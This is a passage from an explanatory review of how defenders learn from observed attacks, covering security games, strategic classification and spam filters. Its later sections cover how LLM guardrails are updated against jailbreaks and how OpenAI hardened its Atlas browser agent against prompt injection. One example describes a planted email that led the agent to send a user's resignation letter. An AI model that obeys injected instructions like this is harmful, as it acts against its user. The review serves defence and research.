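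SHARP also accounts for attackers who adapt to past results. Players who had succeeded at one kind of target tended to choose similar ones in the next round, and those who had failed tended to avoid them. For every round, the model scores each kind of target by subtracting failures from successes and dividing the result by the total number of attacks, so six successes and two failures give a score of 0.5. When the average score is high, the model gives more weight to rewards and less to protection in its prediction for similar targets. A defender who records where attacks happened but not whether they succeeded would miss this effect.

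### How many attacks does a defender need to see?

Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, calculated how many observed attacks are enough to bring a model's prediction error within α of the best model of its kind, with probability at least 1 − δ. All their results contain the factor 1/α², so halving α multiplies this number by at least four. The other factors depend on how flexible the model is. In the table, T is the number of targets, and the last column shows how much the main term grows between 8 and 24 targets when α is 0.1.

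| Model | Main term | Growth from 8 to 24 targets |
|---|---|---|
| SUQR with the same three weights for all targets | log(T/α) | 1.25 times |
| SUQR with a separate constant for each target | T log(T/α) | 3.75 times |
| Any smooth response to protection | T^(T+1)/α^T | About 10⁴² times |

These are worst-case limits, and models can do much better on real data. Sinha and colleagues tested the models on 655 poaching attacks recorded in 2012 in Queen Elizabeth National Park, Uganda, which they divided into 2,423 squares. The most flexible model predicted the number of attacks best, although the table suggests it should have done very badly with so many targets. Its error was 2.15 on a logarithmic scale, against 2.47 and 2.9 for the two SUQR models. The researchers infer that poachers' behaviour may be more complicated than SUQR can capture. On a cleaner but smaller set of choices by online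 workers, the flexible model did worse than SUQR.

More data reduced the error, though less than the factor 1/α² might suggest. When the researchers predicted only whether poachers would attack a square, the error fell from 2.81 with a quarter of the data to 1.80 with all of it. If the error were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attacks, four times as much data would have halved it. Part of the remaining error probably comes from gaps in the records, since rangers can't patrol the whole park and don't find every attack.

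The variety of schedules matters as well as the number of attacks. Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Three Strategies to Success* that three different schedules can be enough to learn how an attacker responds to protection. In their model, each target has a basic attraction and its own sensitivity to protection. Choices reveal only differences in attraction, so with n targets there are 2n − 1 unknowns. The attack frequencies under each schedule provide n − 1 equations, so two schedules give 2n − 2, one too few, and three give enough.

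The schedules must differ clearly at every target, each target must attract some attacks, and the attacker must not change his behaviour during learning. De Nittis and Trovò also report that if payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the defender's estimates of the attacker's values are off by at most ε, the resulting schedule is at most 8ε worse than the best one.

### Why accurate predictions can lead to a poor defence

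Sinha and colleagues also explain why models that predicted attacks well led to poor defences in *Beware the Soothsayer*, by Ford, Nguyen and colleagues. Good accuracy on past data shows only that a model works for the schedules the defender has already used. A defender who plans with the model will usually choose a new schedule, and the model may be wrong about how attackers respond to it.

Suppose the company's guard has always split his time evenly, and 75% of break-ins have been at A. Thieves may like A and ignore the guard, or they may like A but avoid the guard, with a protection weight of −4. Perrault and colleagues chose that value because it resembles those in human experiments. Both explanations fit the past break-ins perfectly, but they lead to very different predictions if the guard's schedule changes.

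| Guard's time at A | Thieves ignore guard: attacks on A | Thieves ignore guard: catch rate | Thieves avoid guard: attacks on A | Thieves avoid guard: catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% | 55% | 57% | 51% |
| 100% | 75% | 75% | 5% | 5% |

A company that believes thieves ignore the guard will keep him at A permanently and expect to catch 75% of them. If thieves in fact avoid him, it will catch 5%, far fewer than before it started to learn. More years of data from the even schedule would not show whether thieves avoid the guard. The company could test this by running a trial with 60% of the guard's time at A. Out of 50 break-ins, about 38 would be at A if thieves ignore him and about 29 if they avoid him.

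Sinha and colleagues' guarantee for the defender holds only if there are past schedules close to both the best schedule and the one computed from the model. Since nobody knows the best schedule in advance, they advise collecting attacks against many different schedules instead of many attacks against a few. Even then, their upper bound on the defender's loss includes a term that shrinks only with the cube root of the prediction error. Because that error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, halving the term can take 64 times as many attacks.

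Another reason for the gap, according to Perrault and colleagues, is that errors of the same size can have very different consequences. In the original two-warehouse example, A accounts for 80% of the total value to the thief, so estimates of 70% and 90% are both wrong by ten percentage points. If the company estimates 70%, it keeps the guard at A 70% of the time, the thief attacks A, and the guard catches him 70% of the time. If it estimates 90%, the thief attacks B, where the guard is present only 10% of the time.

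A less accurate estimate of the attacker's values can even lead to a better defence. Perrault and colleagues consider one guard and three targets that matter equally to the defender but are worth 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the attacker. The best schedule splits the guard's time between the first two. A defender who estimates the values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 still chooses this schedule. With estimates of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, the error on every target is half as large, but the defender wastes about a quarter of the guard's time on the third. The chance of catching the attacker then falls from 50% to about 37%.

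Perrault and colleagues therefore trained a model to maximise the defender's estimated payoff instead of its predictive accuracy. They tested it on data from Nguyen and colleagues' games. Its prediction error was 2–20% higher than a conventionally trained model's, but it usually led to better protection. When they varied the number of attacks, the largest gain they reported was 66%, in the game with 24 targets and one observed attack per training game. The model made smaller errors on the targets that mattered most to the defender and larger errors on the rest.

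The advantage was clear with 24 targets and borderline with eight. With eight targets, the conventional model did better when it had fewer than ten games to learn from. In simulations, the conventional model caught up as data increased. The researchers didn't test the recommended schedules on new players. They used the SUQR formula to calculate how the original players would have responded, so the test can't show what happens if that formula is wrong.

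Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, avoid choosing such a formula by training a neural network to estimate the defender's payoff directly from the schedule, using 5,000 past examples for each game. They report better results than existing methods against attackers who are not perfectly rational. But their attackers were simulated, and few real defenders have tried thousands of different schedules. The network's average error against quantal-response attackers also rose from 0.004 with four targets to 0.104 with 128, in games where payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Because the network predicts only the defender's payoff, it does not describe what the attacker wants, which designers would need to know to correct their attacker model.

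### Planning when the attacker's aims remain uncertain

When several explanations fit the data, a defender can plan for all of them. Suppose the company knows that A accounts for either 80% or 60% of the total value to the thief. If the guard spends just under 80% of nights at A, he catches the first kind of thief about 80% of the time. The second kind goes to B, where the guard catches him about 20% of the time. If the guard spends just under 60% of nights at A, he catches either kind about 60% of the time.

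A cautious company could choose the schedule that risks falling least short of the best one. Keeping the guard at A 80% of the time risks a shortfall of 40 percentage points, while keeping the guard there 60% of the time risks only 20. De Nittis and Trovò describe ARROW, a method that applies this rule to patrols when the defender knows only a range for each payoff. The rule needs no probabilities, but it ignores evidence that one kind of thief is much more likely.

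Adversarial risk analysis, developed by the statistician David Ríos Insua and co-authors, uses attackers' choices of target as evidence about their aims. It uses probability distributions to represent what the defender doesn't know about the attacker, including his values, abilities and beliefs about the defence. The defender draws one possible attacker from these distributions, works out which target he would choose under a given defence schedule, and repeats this thousands of times. The results give the probability of an attack on each target. The defender does the same for other schedules and picks the one with the best expected result. As real attacks occur, the defender uses Bayes' rule to revise the distributions.

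In the warehouse example, the company should keep the guard at A 80% of the time if the probability of the first kind of thief is above two thirds, and 60% of the time otherwise. The best schedule also depends on what thieves believe about the guard. Suppose half of all thieves never watch him and assume he splits his time evenly. They attack A whatever the schedule, so the 80% schedule now catches the second kind of thief half the time on average instead of 20%. The company should then choose that schedule if the probability of the first kind is above one third, rather than two thirds.

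A standard Stackelberg game cannot represent these unobservant thieves, because it assumes that every attacker sees the schedule. That assumption suits a group that spends months planning one large attack better than it suits poachers, who, according to De Nittis and Trovò, attack often and generally do little surveillance. The Bayesian approach requires somebody to supply all the starting distributions, usually from expert judgement, and with few attacks to learn from, the recommended schedule may depend mostly on those judgements. It also doesn't cover types of attacker that were left out of the model. If every simulated thief wants goods to sell, the analysis will not account for a former employee who wants to burn down the warehouse with the least valuable stock.

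## What do manipulated inputs reveal about attackers' costs, knowledge and tools?

An attacker who alters an input leaves more evidence than one who only picks a target. The defender can see what he changed and sometimes how far he would go before giving up, which narrows the range of what the changes could have cost him. The changes can also hint at what he knew about the filter and which software he used, although very different attackers can produce the same altered input.

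### When a manipulation is worth its cost

Most research on this subject assumes that people alter an input only if they gain more from a different decision than the alteration costs them. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) builds a spam filter on this assumption, using naive Bayes, a standard method that adds up word scores. The simulated spammer knows the scores. For each message that the filter would block, he finds the cheapest changes that would get it through, and makes them if they cost less than a delivered message is worth to him. In the simplest test, a delivered message was worth 20 and each added word cost 1, so he could add up to 20 words.

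The improved filter reverses this reasoning. For each message x′ that arrives, it estimates the total probability of all the original spam that the spammer would have sent as x′:

`P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ_(x: A(x) = x′) P(x | spam)`

A(x) is the message the spammer sends when his original message is x. The researchers tested both filters on a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones.

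| What the spammer can do | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Add words, at a fixed cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, at a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter also blocked two legitimate messages, and the improved filter blocked at most one. A spammer who can disguise his messages rarely sends them unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

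These results depend on each side knowing the other's costs and gains exactly. Dalvi and colleagues accept that this is unlikely in practice, and Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) turned the same rule into a general model, in which a designer publishes a classifier and people who know how it works can change their attributes at a cost. The paper gives efficient ways to learn a nearly optimal classifier for a simple class of costs, called separable. It also proves that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The designer in this model knows the costs, whereas a defender facing real attackers has to estimate them.

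### Bounding an attacker's cost

Suppose an online lender accepts applicants who score at least 50, and acceptance is worth 10 to a fraudster. When his true score is 3 points short, he fakes enough evidence to make up the difference. When it is 5 points short, he gives up. If each point costs him the same amount c, then 3c is at most 10 and 5c is at least 10, so c is between 2 and 3.33. He will therefore fake at most 10/c points, a limit between 3 and 5.

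Suppose the lender wants to refuse anyone with a true score below 50. A cut-off of 55 will deter this fraudster, but 53 may not. The lender can narrow the range by watching what he does when his true score is 4 points below the cut-off. If he manipulates his score, his limit is between 4 and 5 points, and if he gives up, it is between 3 and 4.

The lender can find this margin without knowing that acceptance is worth 10. If it were worth 20, the estimated cost per point would double, but the lender would still infer from the fraudster's behaviour that his limit is between 3 and 5 points. This inference also doesn't require the cost to be linear, as long as faking more points always costs more.

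The lender needs to see him give up, because his successes show only that he can fake at least 3 points. Such evidence is often missing, since a fraudster who decides not to apply leaves no record. The higher cut-off also denies loans to honest applicants with scores between 50 and 55, unless they manipulate too.

An attacker's choice of what to change reveals relative costs. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models people as making the change that raises their score most per unit of cost. Suppose an extra year of account history adds 4 points and an extra reference adds 2. If a fraudster fakes only references, a reference must cost him no more than half as much as a year of history. This assumes he knows how many points each adds. If he doesn't, he may be faking references because he doesn't know that account history matters.

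### What can break the inference

The limit of 3 to 5 points applies to one fraudster. Suppose half of all fraudsters can fake up to 2 points and the other half up to 6. The average limit is 4, but a margin of 4 stops only the first half, and a margin of 2.5 would stop them too. The lender needs to know how limits vary across fraudsters, which requires linking each fraudster's attempts or collecting enough data at several cut-offs.

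Gains change too. If the lender doubles the size of its loans and acceptance becomes worth 20, the fraudster's limit rises to between 6 and 10 points if his cost is linear, but only to between about 4.2 and 7.1 if it grows with the square of the number of points. Both kinds of cost fit his past behaviour equally well, so the defender can't use it to tell how much extra margin the larger loans require.

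Attackers' costs may also depend on the defender's earlier decisions. A fraudster who buys software to forge references after one rule change, for instance, can forge more of them cheaply after the next. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) criticises earlier work for treating costs as fixed, and proposes planning in two stages to account for how the current rule will affect later costs.

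Another difficulty is that the defender often doesn't know the original input. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, studied this problem in US health insurance, where the government pays insurers more for patients with more diagnoses. Some insurers report diagnoses their patients don't have. In their model, each insurer has a deterrence parameter λ, and insurers with a lower λ are more willing to cheat. With the simplest reward and cost functions, an insurer whose true diagnosis rate is d* reports a rate of d* + 1/(2λ).

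| Insurer | λ | True rate | Reported rate | Lowest λ that fits the reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| B | 30 | 12% | 13.7% | 3.66 |

An investigator who sees only the reported rates can't rule out that either insurer is completely honest, so λ has no upper limit. Ranking insurers by the lower limit would make B look worse because its patients are sicker, even though A inflates its rate by three times as much.

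Chang and colleagues prove that an investigator can still recover the correct ranking if they can estimate what each insurer would have reported for the other's patients. The estimate requires records of everything that affects both which insurer a patient joins and what that insurer reports. In a simulation with 20 cheating organisations and very different populations, seven audits guided by their best method found an average of 86% of the five worst offenders. A detector that looked for unusual records found 52%, and random audits would find 35%. The method lost its advantage when the populations were alike.

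They also ranked US states by how readily health care providers seemed to add diabetes diagnoses. The ranking correlated with the prevalence of for-profit providers, a suspected cause of false diagnoses. The correlation is weak support because they compared the ranking with 104 statistics. Only one of the five strongest positive correlations had a p-value below 0.05, and about five of the 104 would pass that threshold by chance.

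Honest improvement can also look like manipulation. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) distinguishes the two by whether the correct label changes. A borrower can raise her credit score by paying off debts, which makes her a safer customer, or by hiding them, which does not. The lender may not be able to tell which she did until it sees whether she repays. Learning a classifier that allows for improvement also requires labels from after deployment, according to *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), and those labels depend on which classifier people were responding to.

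### Measuring costs by experiment

A defender can sometimes measure the cost of manipulation directly by paying people to do it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight did this with 1,557 people in Kenya in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They built an app modelled on lending apps that calculate credit scores from phone use. The app offered randomly assigned payments for changing particular habits, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts, and they estimated the cost of changing each habit from how much people changed it.

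Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. People found it harder to change the variation in their call lengths than the average. The researchers built decision rules that accounted for these differences, and offered people money if the app classified them as, say, a high earner. When participants learned how the rules worked, the accuracy of standard rules fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for the new ones. These figures come from the 2020 version of the paper, which the researchers have since revised as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

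The experiment varied the payment and recorded what people did without one, which leaves much less to guess about their gains and original inputs. But ordinary phone users may have very different costs from professional fraudsters, who can automate calls or buy hundreds of phones. A company could better estimate fraudsters' costs by paying security testers to attack its system and recording their time and expenses.

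### Learning a good filter without learning the costs

Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, showed that a defender can improve a filter without ever estimating the attackers' costs. Revealed preferences is an economist's term for what people's choices show about what they want. In each round:

1. The defender publishes a set of weights for the filter.
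2. A sender arrives with an original message and a personal cost of changing it. The defender sees neither.
3. A spammer sends the altered message that gives him the highest score minus cost, where a higher score makes the filter more likely to accept. A legitimate sender changes nothing.
4. The defender sees the message that was sent, learns whether it was spam and adjusts the weights.

The researchers assume that legitimate senders don't manipulate because they want to avoid a filter that works well only if everyone does.

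The method needs the defender's loss to be convex, so that small improvements lead towards the best weights without getting stuck at a worse solution. Dong and colleagues prove that this holds if the spammer's cost depends only on the change he makes, is convex, and more than doubles when he doubles the change. Suppose changing a feature by z costs him 2z². If the feature's weight is 2, he changes the feature by 0.5 and gains 1 point. If the defender doubles the weight to 4, the spammer changes the feature by 1 and gains 4 points, four times as much as before.

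If the cost were simply proportional to the size of the change, the attacker would either change nothing or keep changing the message without limit, because his reward in this model keeps rising with the score. The fraudster in the lending example does stop, because acceptance is worth a fixed amount.

After a legitimate message, the defender can calculate which change to the weights would have reduced the loss. The defender can't do this after spam, because the spammer would have written a different message in response to different weights. The defender therefore adds a small random change to the weights in every round and measures the loss. Averaged over many rounds, these measurements show which direction of change reduces the loss.

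Dong and colleagues measure success by Stackelberg regret, the defender's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed filter, allowing for how spammers would have responded to that filter. If a constant share of senders are spammers, total regret over n messages grows no faster than n^(3/4), so the limit on average regret per message shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4). Halving that limit takes 16 times as many messages, compared with four times if nobody manipulates.

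The guarantee requires a correct label after every message, which few email providers have. It also assumes that spammers respond only to the current filter and never sacrifice a message now to mislead the defender later. The designers get a better filter but still don't know what the spammers' changes cost, so they can't use the result to correct that part of their attacker model.

### Attackers with unknown and different abilities

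How much a defender can learn depends heavily on whether they see the original input. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) studied people who can each change their input up to a personal limit that the defender doesn't know. The defender has a list of possible classifiers, one of which is always right even after manipulation.

If the defender sees each original input before choosing a classifier, they make at most 10 mistakes with 1,024 candidates, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining candidates, as in the earlier example of spam cut-offs. The method ranks the remaining candidates by how far the person would have to move to be accepted, and uses the middle one. If a fraudster moves far enough to be accepted, he would also have fooled every candidate that required a shorter move. If the classifier rejects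 someone it should accept, every candidate that required a longer move would have rejected them too.

If the defender sees the original only after choosing, the worst case rises from 10 mistakes to 1,023, almost one for each candidate. When people come from a stable population instead of arriving in the worst possible order, the number of examples needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. This result and the 10-mistake worst case both assume that the limit on people's changes is a distance the defender knows how to measure. If people can make arbitrary sets of changes, the number of mistakes can be nearly proportional to the number of candidates even when the defender sees every original first.

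It therefore helps to keep records from before people had a reason to manipulate their inputs. A lender might save applicants' account histories from before it announced a new rule, and an email provider might search its decoy accounts for earlier versions of the same spam.

More recent work has not removed the difficulty. The learning algorithm in *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) tolerates some wrong labels, but it uses a manipulation cost that its designers supply. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that a set of classifiers learnable from ordinary data can become unlearnable once people manipulate their inputs, even when everyone has the same very simple costs.

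### Grouping attacks into families

A provider that catches 10,000 altered messages can't study each one, so it needs to group them into attack families. Comparing whole messages can give the wrong groups. Suppose one message advertises pills and another advertises watches, and both replace letters with digits. A third advertises pills but puts its text in a picture. Grouping the two messages that use digits is more useful for repairing the filter than grouping the two that advertise pills.

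To compare alterations, the provider matches each message with its probable original, for example by turning "w1nner" back into "winner". It then records the difference, such as which characters changed and how many, and groups messages with similar differences. Too strict a standard for similarity splits one technique into many small groups, while too loose a standard puts unrelated techniques in the same group.

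Defenders can check a group by building a fix from half of its messages and testing it on the rest. If the fix stops 95% of the other half, the messages probably share a weakness that matters for defence. If it stops only 30%, the group probably contains several techniques. One campaign may use several techniques, so defenders can group messages separately by campaign, using the sender's web links or payment details.

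### Which tool and which model?

An attacker's changes can show which method he used. Of Dalvi and colleagues' three simulated spammers, one adds innocent words, one prefers short words because he wants to add as few characters as possible, and one swaps synonyms. Suppose "conference" lowers a message's spam score by 3 and "talk" lowers it by 1.5. A spammer trying to minimise added words gets more from "conference". One trying to minimise added characters gets 0.3 per character from "conference" and about 0.38 from "talk", so he would tend to use "talk".

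Forensic software could learn such traces from attacks made with known tools, but it would have the same problem as a list of attacker types that omits the real one. Suppose a program distinguishes three known tools and correctly identifies 95% of attacks made with them. If a fifth of new attacks come from a fourth tool, the program misattributes all of those, and its overall accuracy falls to 76%. An "unknown" option would help. If the program chose it for 70% of attacks made with the new tool, but also for 5% of those it would otherwise have identified correctly, its accuracy would be about 86%. Its designers should test it on tools left out of its training, since high accuracy on known tools is weak evidence of how well it will handle new ones.

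Altered inputs can also reveal what an attacker knew. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (2018) gives the example of fraudsters who find out that huge transactions attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. If a bank checks payments above $1,000 and suddenly sees many payments of $990, somebody has probably learned the limit, but the payments don't show whether they found it by trial and error, heard it from an employee or guessed a round number.

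With a more complicated filter, the changes may indicate which version the attacker practised on. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer adds the words that the target filter treats as most innocent. Suppose a provider lists the 20 most innocent words for its March filter and does the same for its June filter. If new spam contains 17 words from the March list and five from the June list, the spammer probably practised on the March filter or a similar one.

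The match may be less precise than it looks. When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter respond to each other over many rounds, the two never reached a stable state. The filter stopped treating words as innocent after spammers used them, then treated them as innocent again once spammers dropped them. A spammer's vocabulary could therefore match every second version of the filter. A substitute filter trained on similar mail could also favour many of the same words, so a match doesn't prove that anyone stole the original.

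A provider that shares its spam filter with two partners could mark each copy by making a different invented word slightly lower a message's spam score. If one of these words turns up in spam, the spammer probably had access to that copy, because a substitute filter trained on ordinary mail would not have learned to treat the word as innocent. The reduction should be small, since anyone who finds the word can use it to get past the filter.

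### Why the method doesn't identify the attacker

Even when investigators are certain which tool produced an attack, the match doesn't identify the person who used it. Criminals sell tools to each other, many people download the same free software, and one person may use several programs. An attacker who knows which traces investigators look for can also imitate someone else's. Investigators need separate evidence, such as payment records or a seized computer, to link an attack to a person.

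Motive is just as hard to infer from an altered input. A criminal could have sent the same malicious PDF that Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues sent through Gmail as a test. A loan applicant who exaggerates her income may plan never to repay, or she may intend to repay but fear that an unfair rule will exclude her. The lender could estimate the same cost per point in both cases.

A defender can repair a filter without knowing who attacked it or why, so the repair may still work if the attribution is wrong, but a false accusation does more harm. Chang and colleagues warn that rankings like theirs could lead to unfounded or malicious accusations, and that some of the accused would be less able than others to defend themselves. They recommend running such a system alongside existing audits at first, without acting on its results.

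## How is a handful of observed attacks turned into a better defence?

When a new attack gets past a filter, the defender often has only a few examples to learn from, and the attacker may change methods before the fix is ready. The defender can block those exact examples, redesign the whole system, or do something in between. Narrow updates are quick and rarely affect legitimate users, but a small change to the attack can defeat them. Broader updates stop more variants but take longer and can introduce new mistakes.

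### From blocking one message to redesigning the filter

Suppose an email provider finds a spam message that got through with "winner" spelt "w1nner". The table lists six possible updates, from narrow to broad.

| Update | Example | Stops the next attack if the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Block the exact input | Block all copies of this message | Sends it again unchanged |
| Write a rule | Read "w1nner" as "winner" | Reuses the same misspelling |
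| Retrain on the attack | Add the message to the training data as spam | Keeps most of the features that the filter learns from it |
| Retrain on generated variants | Train on 1,000 similar messages with other misspellings | Changes the message in ways that resemble the variants |
| Change the threat set | Harden the filter against 40 changed words instead of 20 | Stays within the new limit |
| Redesign the system | Stop ordinary words from lowering a message's spam score | Needs to add ordinary words to get through |

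The provider can make several of these updates in turn. It might block the message within minutes, retrain the filter overnight and spend the next month on a redesign. How well retraining on variants works depends on how well the provider guesses what attackers will try next. For example, training on 1,000 misspellings won't help the filter catch text in a picture.

Changing the threat set corrects the attacker model as well as the filter. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, designed its safeguards to make this easy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company trains filters on artificial examples based on written rules about what is and isn't allowed. When a new threat appears, the developers can rewrite the rules and generate new training data. But a larger threat set can reduce accuracy on legitimate inputs, as it did when researchers trained Google's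 Magika to resist larger changes to files.

### Rapid response to jailbreaks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed watching for new jailbreaks of language models and blocking each whole class after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a defence that resists every jailbreak. They point out that attackers have publicly broken even the best new defences within hours of release.

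To test the idea, the researchers built a benchmark with six attack strategies and three target models: GPT-4o and smaller models from the Llama and Mistral families. Each target had an input guard, a separate model that checks requests before they reach the target. The defender saw a few successful examples of each strategy. Another language model then wrote 1,000 variants per strategy, imitating the style of an example but asking for something different. The researchers compared five ways of using this material.

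| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the guard | Trains the guard on examples, variants and harmless requests | Best on both known strategies and unseen variants |
| Text-matching rules | A language model writes patterns to block | Strong on known strategies, much weaker on unseen variants |
| Simple classifier | Learns from numerical summaries of the requests | Also much weaker on unseen variants |
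| Examples for the guard | Shows the guard the five most similar known attacks | Lost less of its effect on unseen variants |
| Protective text | Adds wording to each request to neutralise attacks | Sometimes better on unseen variants, but gained little from generated ones |

Retraining the guard from one example per strategy cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attempts with the same strategies and by 93.6% on unseen variants. If half of all attempts had originally succeeded, 0.2% and 3.2% respectively would still succeed after retraining. The variants would get through 16 times as often, so even the best method protected much better against the observed strategies than against their close relatives.

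Retraining the guard on repeated copies of the observed examples gave an average attack success rate of 12% over both tests. Retraining it on 1,000 generated variants per strategy lowered this to about 1.3%. For the text-matching rules and the simple classifier, variants only roughly halved the success rate. Using the most capable model to write the variants instead of the least capable one reduced the retrained guard's failures by about 40%, a smaller improvement than writing more variants produced.

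The researchers designed the unseen variants in advance, so the results don't show how the retrained guard would perform against someone who searched for its new weaknesses. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works might find ways to exploit it. The retrained guard wrongly refused only slightly more requests than before, but the researchers measured this on the same public collection of user requests that had supplied harmless training examples. They accept that the guard may have done well partly because it had adjusted to that collection.

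They also assume that the developer can identify a successful attack by reviewing answers that have already reached the user. In the experiments, another model judged which attacks had succeeded. The benchmark therefore measures how well a repair works, but not the time needed to discover the attack. If discovery takes five days and retraining takes six hours, halving the retraining time shortens the total delay by only about 2%.

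Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response alone may not be enough when a single harmful answer can directly cause substantial harm. Rapid response is more promising when an attacker needs many successful exchanges over a long period, because the developer can interrupt the attack. It also helps if people try a new jailbreak on minor requests, such as getting the model to swear, before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

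### Six rounds of updates in production

The closest thing to a field test comes from the Chinese security company Sangfor. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe the update process for its guardrail, a small model that screens the requests and answers of larger ones. The process handles both new jailbreak techniques and harmful topics that the guardrail hasn't learned to recognise. Each round has five steps:

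1. Staff confirm a new threat, describe it and supply at least 30 examples. Their approval also makes it harder for attackers to poison the process.
2. Language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half legitimate.
3. The system checks the labels. It keeps every example that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones.
4. It trains a new guardrail from the original base model, using the examples it has kept from every round.
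5. It releases the new version if it scores at least 95% on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. Otherwise, it trains the model further or generates new examples.

The table gives these scores, which are F-measures, for six threats in the order in which the guardrail learned them.

| Threat | Original guardrail | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
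|---|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak technique | 72.7% | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Second jailbreak technique | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Third jailbreak technique | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

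The guardrail learned each threat and hardly forgot any, but what it learned did little to prepare it for the next one. Updates for earlier threats raised the score on a later threat by 3 to 11 points, and the update for that threat then raised it by a further 11 to 74. These results suggest that a company would have to keep running the process for as long as new kinds of attack appear.

The test requests came mainly from real traffic, and the researchers kept them separate from the training examples. The final guardrail also scored 92% to 97% on attacks the researchers reproduced from three academic papers. However, Sangfor employees co-wrote the study, and it doesn't report how attackers responded to each new version.

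A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's previous manual process. These figures don't include the time it takes to notice an attack, so the full response takes longer. From April to June 2026, the new process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little available training data, because the models that generate the examples are weak in such languages. Staff then took over.

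### Update loops at OpenAI and Anthropic

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for OpenAI's Atlas browser agent, which can read web pages and act on a user's behalf. OpenAI trained a language model to search for prompt injections. The model proposes an attack, tests it in a simulator that shows how the agent would reason and act, and revises it before making a final attempt. When the model finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and looks for ways to improve monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI had already released one agent trained in this way to all Atlas users.

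OpenAI found the attacks that prompted this update through its own search, so the update is better evidence of proactive work than of learning from real attackers. OpenAI says it can also imitate methods it observes in use and feed them into the loop, but gives no example. It reports that the automated attacker found strategies that human testers and outside reports had missed. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

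These findings suggest that the search is useful. But OpenAI gives no attack success rate from before or after the update, so its claim that the loop can materially reduce risk has not been publicly tested. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had built rapid response systems for Atlas, and that users were already sharing successful prompt injections against the browser. Two months later, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) covered OpenAI's admission that such attacks may never be fully solved.

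Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an update that replaced much of the company's system. Anthropic reports that the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but further testing revealed two broad classes of attack that still worked. The company concluded that part of the weakness came from checking inputs and outputs separately, because a harmful answer can look harmless without the request.

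Anthropic replaced its old filters with one classifier that examines the request and the answer together. Training the old filters on the new attacks would still have left each one examining only half of every exchange. In tests by people trying to break it, the new classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but required 50% more computing power. The developers then added a first check that needs little computing power and uses the model's internal signals to select exchanges for closer examination. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting system.

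| Measure | First version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused because of the system | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Universal jailbreaks found by testers | One | None |

A universal jailbreak is one that works for many different harmful requests. The new version's refusal rate was measured over a month of real traffic. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse 500 of them instead of 3,800.

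The evidence on security comes from more than 1,700 hours of testing, in which people made 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. Someone who finds a weakness can use it repeatedly, so the share of attacks that succeed in practice could be higher than one in 198,000. All these figures are Anthropic's own, but the company does invite outsiders to look for weaknesses, as *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (Anthropic, 2025) describes. This gives the loop a source of attacks beyond the company's staff.

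### Retraining on manipulated malware

Retraining can fail even when the defender sees many examples of an attack. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested this on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained malware detectors on the first year's apps, then updated them every month using the correct labels of the 400 new apps each detector was least sure about. The results cover the last 30 months.

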